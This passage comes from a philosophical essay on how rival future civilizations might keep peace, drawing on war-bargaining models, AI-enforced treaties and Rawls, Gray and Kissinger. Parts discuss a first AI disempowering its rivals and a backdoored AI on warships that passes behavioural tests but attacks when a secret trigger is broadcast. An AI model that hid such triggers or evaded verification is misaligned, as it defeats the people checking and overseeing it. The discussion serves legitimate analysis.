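C might accept this. It would always have less than A, but A could no longer threaten to conquer it. The people inside C might have stronger grounds to object, since the same advantage would protect rulers who forced their religion on them.

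In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says that people often tell him they are confident defenders will have this advantage, and that his reaction is "Wow." He says he is no expert on the physics, but his surprise seems justified. The detailed case consists largely of one essay by a non-physicist, and its central assumption, that we can already describe all the important weapons, is hard to test. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. This is one person's guess, but it leaves a one-in-five chance that defence lacks the advantage, which is a large risk for an arrangement that is supposed to last for ever.

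Carlsmith also suggests that if the optimists are wrong, civilizations might have to keep building up their arsenals, and that agreements to stop would not work with a rival that valued growth or weapons for their own sake.

### Weapons that destroy without conquering

An advantage for defenders usually means that they can keep others from taking what they hold, but they may still be unable to keep others from destroying it. Vacuum decay is the most extreme example. Physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If some event pushed a small region into a more stable one, a bubble would spread from it at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

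Nobody knows whether a civilization could trigger this. The same commenter put the chance at about 40%, based on conversations with people who seemed well informed. Natural collisions between cosmic rays reach far higher energies than any machine on Earth and have evidently not set it off, so triggering it would presumably take something much more extreme.

If a civilization could trigger vacuum decay, forts and moving habitats would be useless against the expanding bubble. The bubble would give almost no warning, and a habitat could escape only if it were already so far away that the expansion of the universe kept the bubble from ever reaching it. The bubble would also consume whoever started it, so an attacker could use it to threaten everyone, including itself, but not to gain a planet.

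Such a weapon might let D, with its 10 units, ruin A as completely as A could ruin D, so the others could not safely divide D among themselves. But every civilization would be at the mercy of every other, and of any group inside one that obtained the weapon. Deterrence would fail against anyone who wanted the universe to end. The only protection would be to stop people from building the trigger. Since a single failure anywhere could be fatal, A, B and C would each have to let the others inspect their territory. That is a strong argument for at least one shared institution, even if defenders have every other advantage.

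### Where only retaliation would be left

Denial looks most plausible between prepared civilizations in different galaxies, where retaliation is a weak deterrent. If A fired at C from 2.5 million light years away, C's reply would land five million years after A had fired. A would know a reply might be coming and could spend the whole time dispersing, so C would have to rely on being hard to destroy.

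Between neighbouring stars the situation is nearly reversed. C's counterattack would reach A within about eight years, soon enough to matter to A, but C's defences might not hold. The essay *Colder War* lists what made a first strike so tempting early in the Cold War: attacks could come from everywhere at once, each was devastating, nobody could block them, and nobody could see them coming in time to retaliate. Beams would meet all these conditions against a civilization that had built everything around its stars. If C kept even some of its lasers on unpredictable orbits, enough might survive to strike back. Hiding enough weapons to ruin A is much easier than making a whole civilization impossible to hit, so C would probably be able to retaliate long before its defences were good enough to make retaliation unnecessary.

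Civilization B could hope to keep settlers from rival civilization A off its planets, but however far away A was, B could never rely on defences alone to stop A from burning them. A would hold back only if it feared retaliation or accepted a rule against such attacks.

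## Could rivals bind themselves before power shifts?

A might accept a rule against burning B's planets, but the rule would protect B only if A still obeyed it after growing strong enough to break it safely. Each side has to consider what the other will do once the balance of power changes. If one side expects something bad enough, it may start a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

### Why rivals fight when a deal would be cheaper

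Suppose A and B are quarrelling over a group of planets worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning them all in a war, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 0.4 to each on average, so both would do better under any division that gave A between 0.4 and 0.6. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such divisions exist under very broad conditions, and asked why rational states would ever fail to agree on one.

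One of his answers is that each side has reason to hide or exaggerate what it knows about its own strength. Before the war of 1904, Japan was stronger than most Russians believed, but it could not just tell them so. The Russians had no reason to believe such a claim, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have spoiled its plan.

His other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one would later have reason to break it. This can happen even if nobody hides anything. Superintelligent AI might let A and B judge each other's strength and aims almost perfectly, which would end most bluffing but not solve the commitment problem.

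Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a planet that C's religion holds sacred. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since the sides could draw lots or offer something else in return. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that both sides would always do better with a lottery with the same odds as the war than by fighting. The difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result, so disputes over such prizes are commitment problems too.

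A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect. Suppose A would win 80% of the time if it struck first but only 30% of the time if B did. With the same costs as before, A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.7, and B only if it gets at least 0.6, but these shares add up to more than the 1 available. Fearon compares such rivals to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't make them cooperate, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Civilizations around neighbouring stars might be in this position. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace by themselves, but thinks they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept.

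Concessions can also be dangerous if they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes Fearon's later result that rivals can avoid war if each small concession shifts power only slightly. The stronger side then gains one small concession after another, none of them worth fighting over. War becomes likely when a single concession shifts power abruptly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. If strength is additive, A, B and C face such a jump at half of all resources.

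### When a declining power attacks

Fearon thinks the fear of decline has mattered more in history than the fear of a surprise attack. Suppose A and B divide resources worth 1 in every period, for ever. A's chance of winning a war is *p* now, but it will fall to *p*′ next period and stay there. A war would cost A *c* and B *k* in every period from then on. A values next period's resources at only *d* times as much as this period's, so the closer *d* is to 1, the more patient A is. War now is worth

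(*p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*)

to A. To prevent it, B can give A everything in the present period, which is worth 1. But B can't credibly promise to be as generous later. By then it could fight and expect 1 − *p*′ − *k* per period, so it will not accept less. That leaves at most *p*′ + *k* for A, and peace is therefore worth at most

1 + *d*(*p*′ + *k*)/(1 − *d*).

Powell derived the general form of this limit on what a rising side can credibly offer. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each side loses 0.1 per period from war.

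| | *d* = 0.8 | *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| War now is worth | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Peace is worth at most | 2.2 | 3.7 |

A attacks if it is patient enough and otherwise keeps the peace, with the switch at about *d* = 0.86. When A is patient, it cares less about B's one generous period than about the endless run of poor ones that follows. Patience therefore leads A to attack here, although it often helps rivals cooperate by making them care more about the future cooperation they would lose by cheating.

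Even an extremely patient A will attack only if its chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the chance falls by 0.3 and the costs total 0.2. If war cost each side 0.15 or more, peace would always be possible.

In Fearon's own version of the model, each side suffers the losses from war only once, so any lasting decline in A's chance of winning, however small, gives A a reason to attack if it is patient enough. Suppose the two sides divide 1 unit each period, each would lose 1 unit in a war, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.45. At *d* = 0.99, war is worth 49 units to A and peace at most about 46.5. Rivals who can rebuild after a war may therefore be in more danger than rivals such as B, whose burned planets would be lost for good.

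The speed of the decline also matters. If A's chance fell first to 0.35 and then to 0.2, B could give up everything for two periods. At *d* = 0.9, peace would be worth up to 4.3 to A, more than the 4.0 from war. Powell concludes that the danger comes from shifts of power that are both large and rapid. But what counts as rapid depends on how patient the parties are. If A discounted the future by only 0.1% per century, even a shift over a century or two would be rapid, because the shift would have to take about 15,000 years, with B giving up everything in the meantime, before peace was as good as war.

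These results assume that there are only two sides, that both know all the numbers, and that one war settles everything permanently. They also assume that each side values an even chance of having everything as highly as a certain half. That assumption fits A, since twice as many planets can hold twice as many happy minds, but a civilization that mainly wanted to survive would be less willing to gamble. The model also leaves out C, which might later help A stop B from becoming too strong. If defence had a large enough advantage over attack, B's growth would hardly change A's chances.

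In the model, A fears the peace it would have to accept later, not an attack by B. German leaders had a similar worry in 1914. A stronger Russia might never have invaded Austria-Hungary, but it could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and nobody would have believed a Russian promise not to. Fearon thinks this worry made Germany more willing to risk war, but not that it was enough to cause one.

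A could have reason to attack and end the balance even if it did not expect to decline. Powell points out that deterring a rival indefinitely may cost more than trying to eliminate it. If A had to spend 0.15 per period on arms to protect its half of the resources, peace would be worth 0.35 per period, but war would be worth 0.4, provided the winner no longer needed to arm.

### How quickly AI could shift power

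Power could shift much faster while states are still racing to build superintelligence than it would between mature civilizations. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft paper, examine what they call the polarity problem: how likely is it that a single AI system will end up dominant, and not several? They assume that the first powerful AI will try to disempower its rivals, and that each rival will try to prepare a defence. The first AI ends up dominant if

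attack time < lag time + defence time,

where the lag is how far the rival's development is behind. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare. A rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days for its defence will be ready with 12 days to spare. But if an attack takes only 6 days and the rival is 60 days behind, it will lose before it can even begin to prepare.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to work with probabilities. In one of their examples, someone who expects the lag to last months and both attack and defence to take days should put the chance of a single dominant AI at 92% or more. They tentatively think attacks will probably be quicker than defences and quicker than the rival can catch up, either of which would be enough for one AI to dominate.

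They would prefer several AIs to a single winner, though they accept that people might still die in wars between the AIs. If each AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large group would.

In their simple model, the rival can only defend itself. Fearon's reasoning suggests that it might attack first, while the leader is still vulnerable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, makes this argument about states. It puts the chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage over all others above 50%. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking earlier promises, so its rivals might go to war beforehand, even if it sincerely meant to share the benefits. Secrecy would make a deal harder still, because satellites can show how large a data centre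 is but not which AI is running inside it.

Another essay, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, argues that such an unstable period cannot last long. It gives a 17% chance that one state will come to dominate, a 25% chance that no state will gain a decisive advantage this century, and a 58% chance that humanity will be destroyed or lose control. These are personal guesses that rest mainly on the judgement that a bid for dominance would end in catastrophe three times out of four, and an attempt to share power one time in four. In one of the essay's more hopeful scenarios, states deter one another with threats of sabotage, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, until they agree on a treaty that superintelligent AI systems enforce.

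### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests how such a treaty might solve commitment problems. Parties with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The paper calls the idea speculative and spends only a few sentences on it.

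MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how two countries could bind themselves by treaty. Every military and police AI in both countries would have to be loyal to the treaty, and each country would verify this by examining the inner workings of the other's systems. The AI systems would also watch for anyone trying to build forces with other loyalties. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if people learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal structure.

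A and B could do this without a common fleet. A would keep its 120 units and B its 100, but A's ships would refuse an order to attack B.

Such a treaty could prevent the war in the example. At *d* = 0.9, a permanent guarantee of half the resources is worth 5.0 to each side, while a war now is worth 4.0 to each. B would give up the chance to exploit its later strength, and A would have no reason to attack. But avoiding war gives B a reason to sign only while A can still threaten it, so deterrence would have to hold until the treaty took effect.

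Ordinary treaties leave enforcement to their members. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes one such treaty in its *Summary* (2026) of a proposed agreement against building superintelligence. Members could impose sanctions on a state that broke the ban and, if nothing else worked, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Each time, some member would have to decide that acting was worth the risk, and a powerful offender might deter them all. With an AI enforcer, the members would have made that decision in advance.

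### From deterrence to a common authority

A could not attack B if A's own fleet refused the order, whereas B's missiles can only deter an attack. B would no longer have to rely on its own strength or on A's fear, even in disputes too small to be worth a war. If every star system had a copy of the enforcer, help would not have to travel for centuries to reach B.

A might still build a second fleet that would obey it, but until that fleet existed, B would face what Pettit counts as only a risk of domination.

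Whether the treaty amounts to constitutional provision depends on whether its members control the enforcer after they sign. The treaty would address Wood's main complaint about Kant's league, that a member could resign one day and attack the next. But Wood also wants members to be able to contest an authority's decisions. If the enforcer applied fixed terms and heard no complaints, members could neither challenge its rulings nor change the terms. If they could do both, it would be a common authority under their control, though with a much narrower task than a global state.

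An enforcer could also help A and B conspire against C, because guaranteeing B's safety would remove B's main reason not to join an attack. C therefore has to be a party to the agreement from the start, or at least sign before A and B can bind themselves without C.

### Cheating and mistakes

The most obvious way to cheat is to keep some forces outside the treaty. Suppose A secretly builds 20 units of warships around a distant star. To conquer B, they would have to fight both B's fleet and A's own declared fleet, which is loyal to the treaty, so cheating on that scale would be pointless for conquest. But 20 units of hidden lasers might be enough to burn B's planets, and a single hidden device would be enough if vacuum decay is possible. The treaty would therefore protect its members better against conquest than against destruction. Disarmament would make the problem worse, since a small hidden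 force matters more when everyone else has few weapons.

A secretly disloyal AI could also pass verification. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution might check its AI systems by testing them in simulated crises that they could not tell from real ones, inspecting their reasoning, and regularly resetting them to a version that had passed. But they point out that an AI might misbehave only when it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. A could build this trigger into the AI on its warships, keep the factors secret and broadcast them on the day of the attack. Tests of behaviour alone would not reveal the trigger, so B would have to inspect the systems' reasoning or supervise them whenever they met something new. Finnveden and colleagues also generally assume that the testers are at least as capable as the systems they test,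 which B could not count on if A's AI was much more capable than B's.

The treaty could prevent war even if verification was imperfect. In the example, A would still prefer the treaty as long as it thought the chance that B's forces would betray it at once and take everything was below 20%, because 80% of 5.0 is 4.0. Freedom requires more than that, since a republican would hardly call A secure against B if there were a one-in-five chance that B secretly had the power to destroy it.

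Terms that suited everyone at first may stop making sense. A treaty that divided up planets might not specify who could use the space between them, or what should happen if part of C wanted to become independent. An enforcer could avoid such questions by preventing change. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution might halt technological progress, or whole areas of philosophy, to keep its goals from becoming unclear. They think it could be better to let an institution change only through approved means, such as voting or moral reflection. For A, B and C, that would mean a procedure for amending the treaty. But amendments would raise the same voting problem as orders to a common fleet, since either any one member could block them or any two could impose them on the third.

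The enforcer might also have been wrong from the beginning, perhaps because its designers misunderstood what B meant by "untouched". Backup copies and majority votes among them would protect it from later corruption, but they would also preserve the original mistake. If nobody could switch the enforcer off, the three would have built a master of the kind that Sparrow warned about, but if any single member could, it would bind nobody. They could require all three to agree to any correction, but A would then veto correcting any mistake that favoured A.

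Another solution is a treaty that expires unless every member renews it. MacAskill notes that a treaty can be worth having without lasting forever. In the example with *d* = 0.9, guaranteeing A half the resources for seven periods would be enough for it to keep the peace, even if it received only 0.3 per period after that. At *d* = 0.99, the guarantee would have to last 69 periods. More patient rivals would therefore have to live with the enforcer's mistakes for longer.

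## Can rivals with different values settle on more than a truce?

A, B and C need an enforcer mainly because each would break their treaty if it could do so safely. They would need an enforcer much less if each thought the terms were right. Whether they could ever think so depends on their values as well as their strength, since two equally strong civilizations might respect the same border for different reasons.

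### Would the stronger side still keep the rules?

*The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) describes two ways in which people with opposing beliefs can live under the same rules. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the rules only because it would not currently gain by breaking them. In an overlapping consensus, each side supports the rules for moral reasons drawn from its own beliefs, and these reasons may differ from the other side's.

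His example of a modus vivendi is a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Sensible negotiators make sure that neither state would gain by breaking it and that both know this. Each state then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change.

Rawls distinguishes a truce from a deeper agreement by asking what a party would do if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test. Both thought that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have ended toleration once dominant. Something like this happened in France. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes gave Protestants limited freedom of worship, and the crown let them keep garrisons in dozens of fortified towns. By 1629 the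 crown had taken the towns back, and in 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict.

A, B and C would fail the test too. If A grew to 200 units while B shrank to 60 and C to 40, A would start filling B's planets. In an overlapping consensus, A would respect the border anyway.

A republican would then see A as another kindly master, so consensus can't replace outside checks on A. But consensus could supply the shared standards that a constitution alone cannot.

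### How a truce can become a consensus

Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could turn into an overlapping consensus over generations. People accept toleration reluctantly at first, because the alternative is endless civil war. Most of them have never worked out exactly what their religion or philosophy implies for politics, so they can come to value the arrangement without deciding whether their doctrine allows it. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise the doctrine and keep the arrangement. Trust also grows as each side sees the other keep the rules. Rawls suggested that it is hard to believe in the damnation of people "with whom we have long cooperated on fair terms".

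The Catholic Church eventually revised its doctrine and endorsed religious freedom in 1965. But this was 410 years after the Catholic and Lutheran princes of Germany first agreed to tolerate each other, and the Thirty Years' War came in between.

The process depends on people being vague about what they believe, and civilizations run by AI might not be. If an AI enforced C's founding doctrine to the letter, it would notice any conflict with the treaty at once and side with the doctrine. Rawls also assumed that people tend to do their part when they see others doing theirs, and he was writing about societies with a long democratic tradition. A, B and C might have neither that tendency nor that tradition. Their best chance of reaching a consensus would come before they made their values permanent. If they were still only obeying a truce at that point, it would probably remain a truce, but if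 they already endorsed the settlement, their endorsement could last as long as their values.

### Is a truce good enough?

The British philosopher John Gray, in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), denies that a modus vivendi is second best. He thinks people can live well in many ways, some of which are neither better nor worse than one another, so there is no single best way of life for everyone to agree on. In his view, people need common institutions to live together in peace, but not common values. Even shared values may not prevent conflict. He observes that opposing communities in Israel and Northern Ireland may appeal to the same principles of justice and still disagree about who has been wronged. Similarly, two civilizations that both wanted happy minds might fight over what kind of happy mind to create.

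Gray doesn't approve of every peaceful settlement, since he thinks some regimes are thoroughly illegitimate. Enzo Rossi (2017), in *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?*, explains that the limits on which settlements Gray accepts come from a few basic interests that all humans happen to share. Gray calls the rights that protect these interests "convenient articles of peace". Some critics object that this standard would still allow many unjust settlements. Rossi replies that if values conflict as deeply as Gray thinks, there is no neutral idea of fairness by which to judge a settlement.

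This defence is harder to apply to A, B and C. Gray thinks values conflict because the needs of our common human nature compete, and he admits that genetic engineering might one day change that nature. Civilizations run by AI might have no common nature, and so no basic interests in common. They also wouldn't accept his reason for welcoming a truce, because A doesn't think that keeping a planet empty is just another good way to live.

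Roger Hausheer objects in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of the book, that members of a warrior nation might prefer to dominate others or die fighting. He adds that what one group considers peaceful coexistence may seem like interference to another. C might see sending missionaries to A as peaceful, while A saw it as an attack on its people's minds. Rossi accepts that some groups may see their basic interests as incompatible, which would make a modus vivendi impossible, but he expects this to be rare. That is reasonable to expect of humans, but it is little evidence about A, B and C.

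### Rules without a shared morality

Many arrangements lie between a bare truce and a moral consensus. Hedley Bull (1977), in *The Anarchical Society*, argued that states can form a society if they recognise some common interests and see themselves as bound by common rules. He counted the balance of power among this society's institutions, by which he meant sets of habits and practices that serve common goals, whether or not they involve an organisation.

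Waltz thought a balance could form without anyone intending it, while Bull thought states knowingly maintain it and argue about its ground rules. A, B and C might agree, for example, that anyone may send weapons to the weaker side in a dispute. If B then armed C against A, A would dislike it but would not treat it as an act of war. Bull didn't think rules could replace strength, since law and diplomacy would collapse without a balance to support them. *The Anarchical Society* also warns that international society "is always in competition with the elements of a state of war".

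In *A World Restored* (1957), a study of the peace that followed Napoleon's defeat, Henry Kissinger argued that stability came from legitimacy, which he distinguished from justice. An order is legitimate if all the major powers accept its framework, including its limits on states' aims and methods. Wars can still break out, but they are fought over adjustments within the framework. An order is revolutionary if a major power finds the framework itself oppressive. Only making its opponents harmless can reassure such a power, and "absolute security for one power means absolute insecurity for all others".

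An order can be legitimate in this sense even if nobody is entirely happy with it. Kissinger thought stability required every power to be somewhat dissatisfied, because an order that fully satisfied one would leave the rest with nothing they wanted. A and B could both accept an order in which B kept some planets empty and A filled others, without either thinking the other was right. But Kissinger also thought no power, however secure, would accept a settlement that completely denied its vision of itself. A ban on creating new minds would deny A's vision of itself, and compulsory worship would deny both A's and B's.

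Agreement among strong powers can leave weaker peoples less free, as it did in Naples. According to a passage reproduced on the history blog Roads to the Great War (2017), the Austrian statesman Metternich wanted a doctrine of legitimacy because a balance of power limits aggression but doesn't prevent it. Austria, whose many nationalities made it vulnerable to revolution, claimed a general right to intervene against unrest. In 1821, its army overthrew a constitutional government in Naples with the support of Russia and Prussia.

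### How little do they have to share?

A, B and C might only need to agree not to destroy one another, to keep promises, and to respect settled borders. They could want this for different reasons, since each needs some security to pursue its own aims.

Even this short list could cause disputes. A promise is useless if one side thinks promises to outsiders aren't binding. The religious reformer Jan Hus attended a church council under a royal promise of safe conduct, but was burned at the stake in 1415 because the council held that no ruler's promise could protect a heretic from it. Agreeing on borders also doesn't settle what may cross them. A, B and C would have to agree on whether C may send missionaries and whether A may take in people who flee from C. They therefore need something like Pettit's list of sovereign liberties.

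Different values can make a truce easier to keep. Suppose A and B are dividing two regions of space, one with bright stars and few planets, the other with dim stars and many planets. Each values the two regions together at 10. A values the bright region at 8 and the dim one at 2, while B values them at 3 and 7. If each takes the region it prefers, A has 8 and B has 7. If a war would reduce each side's total by 1 and give the winner both regions, A would gain by fighting only if its chance of winning was above 90%, and B only if its chance was above 80%. If they had the same values and each held half the total value, either would gain by fighting if its chance of winning was above 60%.

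A truce between rivals who want different things can therefore survive a larger shift in power. It is still only a modus vivendi, because A will attack if it becomes strong enough. The truce would also be less secure if B hated what A did in its own region enough to accept losses to stop it.

### Rivals that want only growth

Some rivals might not want such a deal. In his July 2025 talk, Carlsmith considers agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them locusts, a name he later regretted because it makes them sound like pests.

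Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. One is competition that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose A and B race to settle distant galaxies, and each burns 40% of the resources it reaches in order to travel faster. Both would prefer to slow down, so an agreement, perhaps enforced by AI systems, could solve the problem.

The other problem is that some values may put those who hold them at a disadvantage that no agreement can remove. A civilization E that wants only growth would burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster, but A would not, because it wants to fill the galaxy with happy minds. If both started from the same place at the same time, with A expanding at 90% of the speed of light and E at 90.9%, E would be 9 million light years ahead after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. E would reach every distant galaxy first. A could not persuade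 E to slow down, because E does not regard the burned galaxies as a loss.

Some people hope that good values carry no such disadvantage, because those who hold them can copy any strategy that works for their rivals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian and a machine that wants only paperclips could compete in the same way until the end, when one would build happy minds and the other paperclips. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail, and not only against rivals like E. Civilizations that refuse to lie, have fragile bodies to protect, or stop to reflect before expanding might all fall behind rivals without these limits. B already has such a handicap, since it can't take its planets apart to make itself harder to hit.

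E closely resembles Kissinger's revolutionary power. It might still respect a border if it expected that an attack would fail and that losing would slow its growth. But its neighbours would then depend entirely on their defences, and Carlsmith is not confident that defenders will have the advantage.

He admits he chose E's values to make the problem as hard as possible, and real rivals may be less extreme. But long competition could favour those who want power for its own sake over those who want it as a means to something else. He is also unsure how bad a future full of such agents would be. They would have to be very intelligent, and perhaps any mind intelligent enough to reflect on itself is conscious. He still thinks such a future could be bad enough that people should not simply let it happen.

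To prevent it, A, B and C might have to forbid anyone to create minds with E's values, and perhaps limit expansion, reproduction, new technology and weapons everywhere. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Such controls could lead to tyranny or permanent stagnation, and they would not help against aliens who already had E's values. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of control over this sort of competition.

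Inspectors would have to examine what minds want as well as what weapons they build, and someone would have to decide which desires to forbid. The danger for B is that A could use that authority much as Austria used its right to intervene. B might also want to classify A as a locust, because A always wants more minds. But A, unlike E, would agree to expand more slowly if that left more resources for happy minds. A ban that covered only values like E's might be acceptable to all three, provided that none of them controlled the inspectors alone.

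### Which pairs could endorse a settlement?

A is the least likely of the three to support a settlement for moral reasons. Rawls doubted that utilitarians could join an overlapping consensus, because suppressing some people's liberties might maximise total welfare. The same doubt applies to A. While its rivals are strong, respecting the border leaves more happy minds because it avoids a war. Once A could take B's planets with few losses, the same reasoning would favour taking them. Rawls hoped that utilitarians might still support fair rules as the best means to long-run welfare. A could reason this way as long as it needed other civilizations to trust it, but probably not afterwards.

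Whether B has reason to break the settlement depends on what it values. If it wants as many untouched worlds as possible, it has as much reason as A to break the settlement when it can. But if its principle is that it must never disturb a world itself, it could leave A's planets to A no matter how strong it became.

C might find a religious reason to tolerate A and B. Thomas Aquinas held that nobody should force the faith on people who had never accepted it, because belief depends on the will. But he thought heretics could be compelled to keep their promises to the Church. If C believed something similar, it could sincerely endorse its borders with A and B while still forcing its religion on its own population.

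B and C are therefore the most promising pair. If B's principle governs only its own conduct and C rejects forced conversion abroad, each could keep to the settlement even if it became dominant. They would still have to agree about missionaries, but C would have little reason to object to B's empty planets, since no unbelievers live there.

A and C could strike a bargain without changing their values. A wants minds to be happy and doesn't care what they believe, so it could raise its new minds in C's religion. C might endorse this arrangement, but A would only comply with it, and would stop if the religion made its minds less happy and C was too weak to resist. The bargain would also endanger B, because A and C would then both want to fill B's planets with happy believers.

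At most, one side seems likely to endorse a settlement between A and B. B might sincerely accept that A has the right to fill its own planets, but B would still need its missiles, because A would keep to the settlement only as long as it benefited from doing so.
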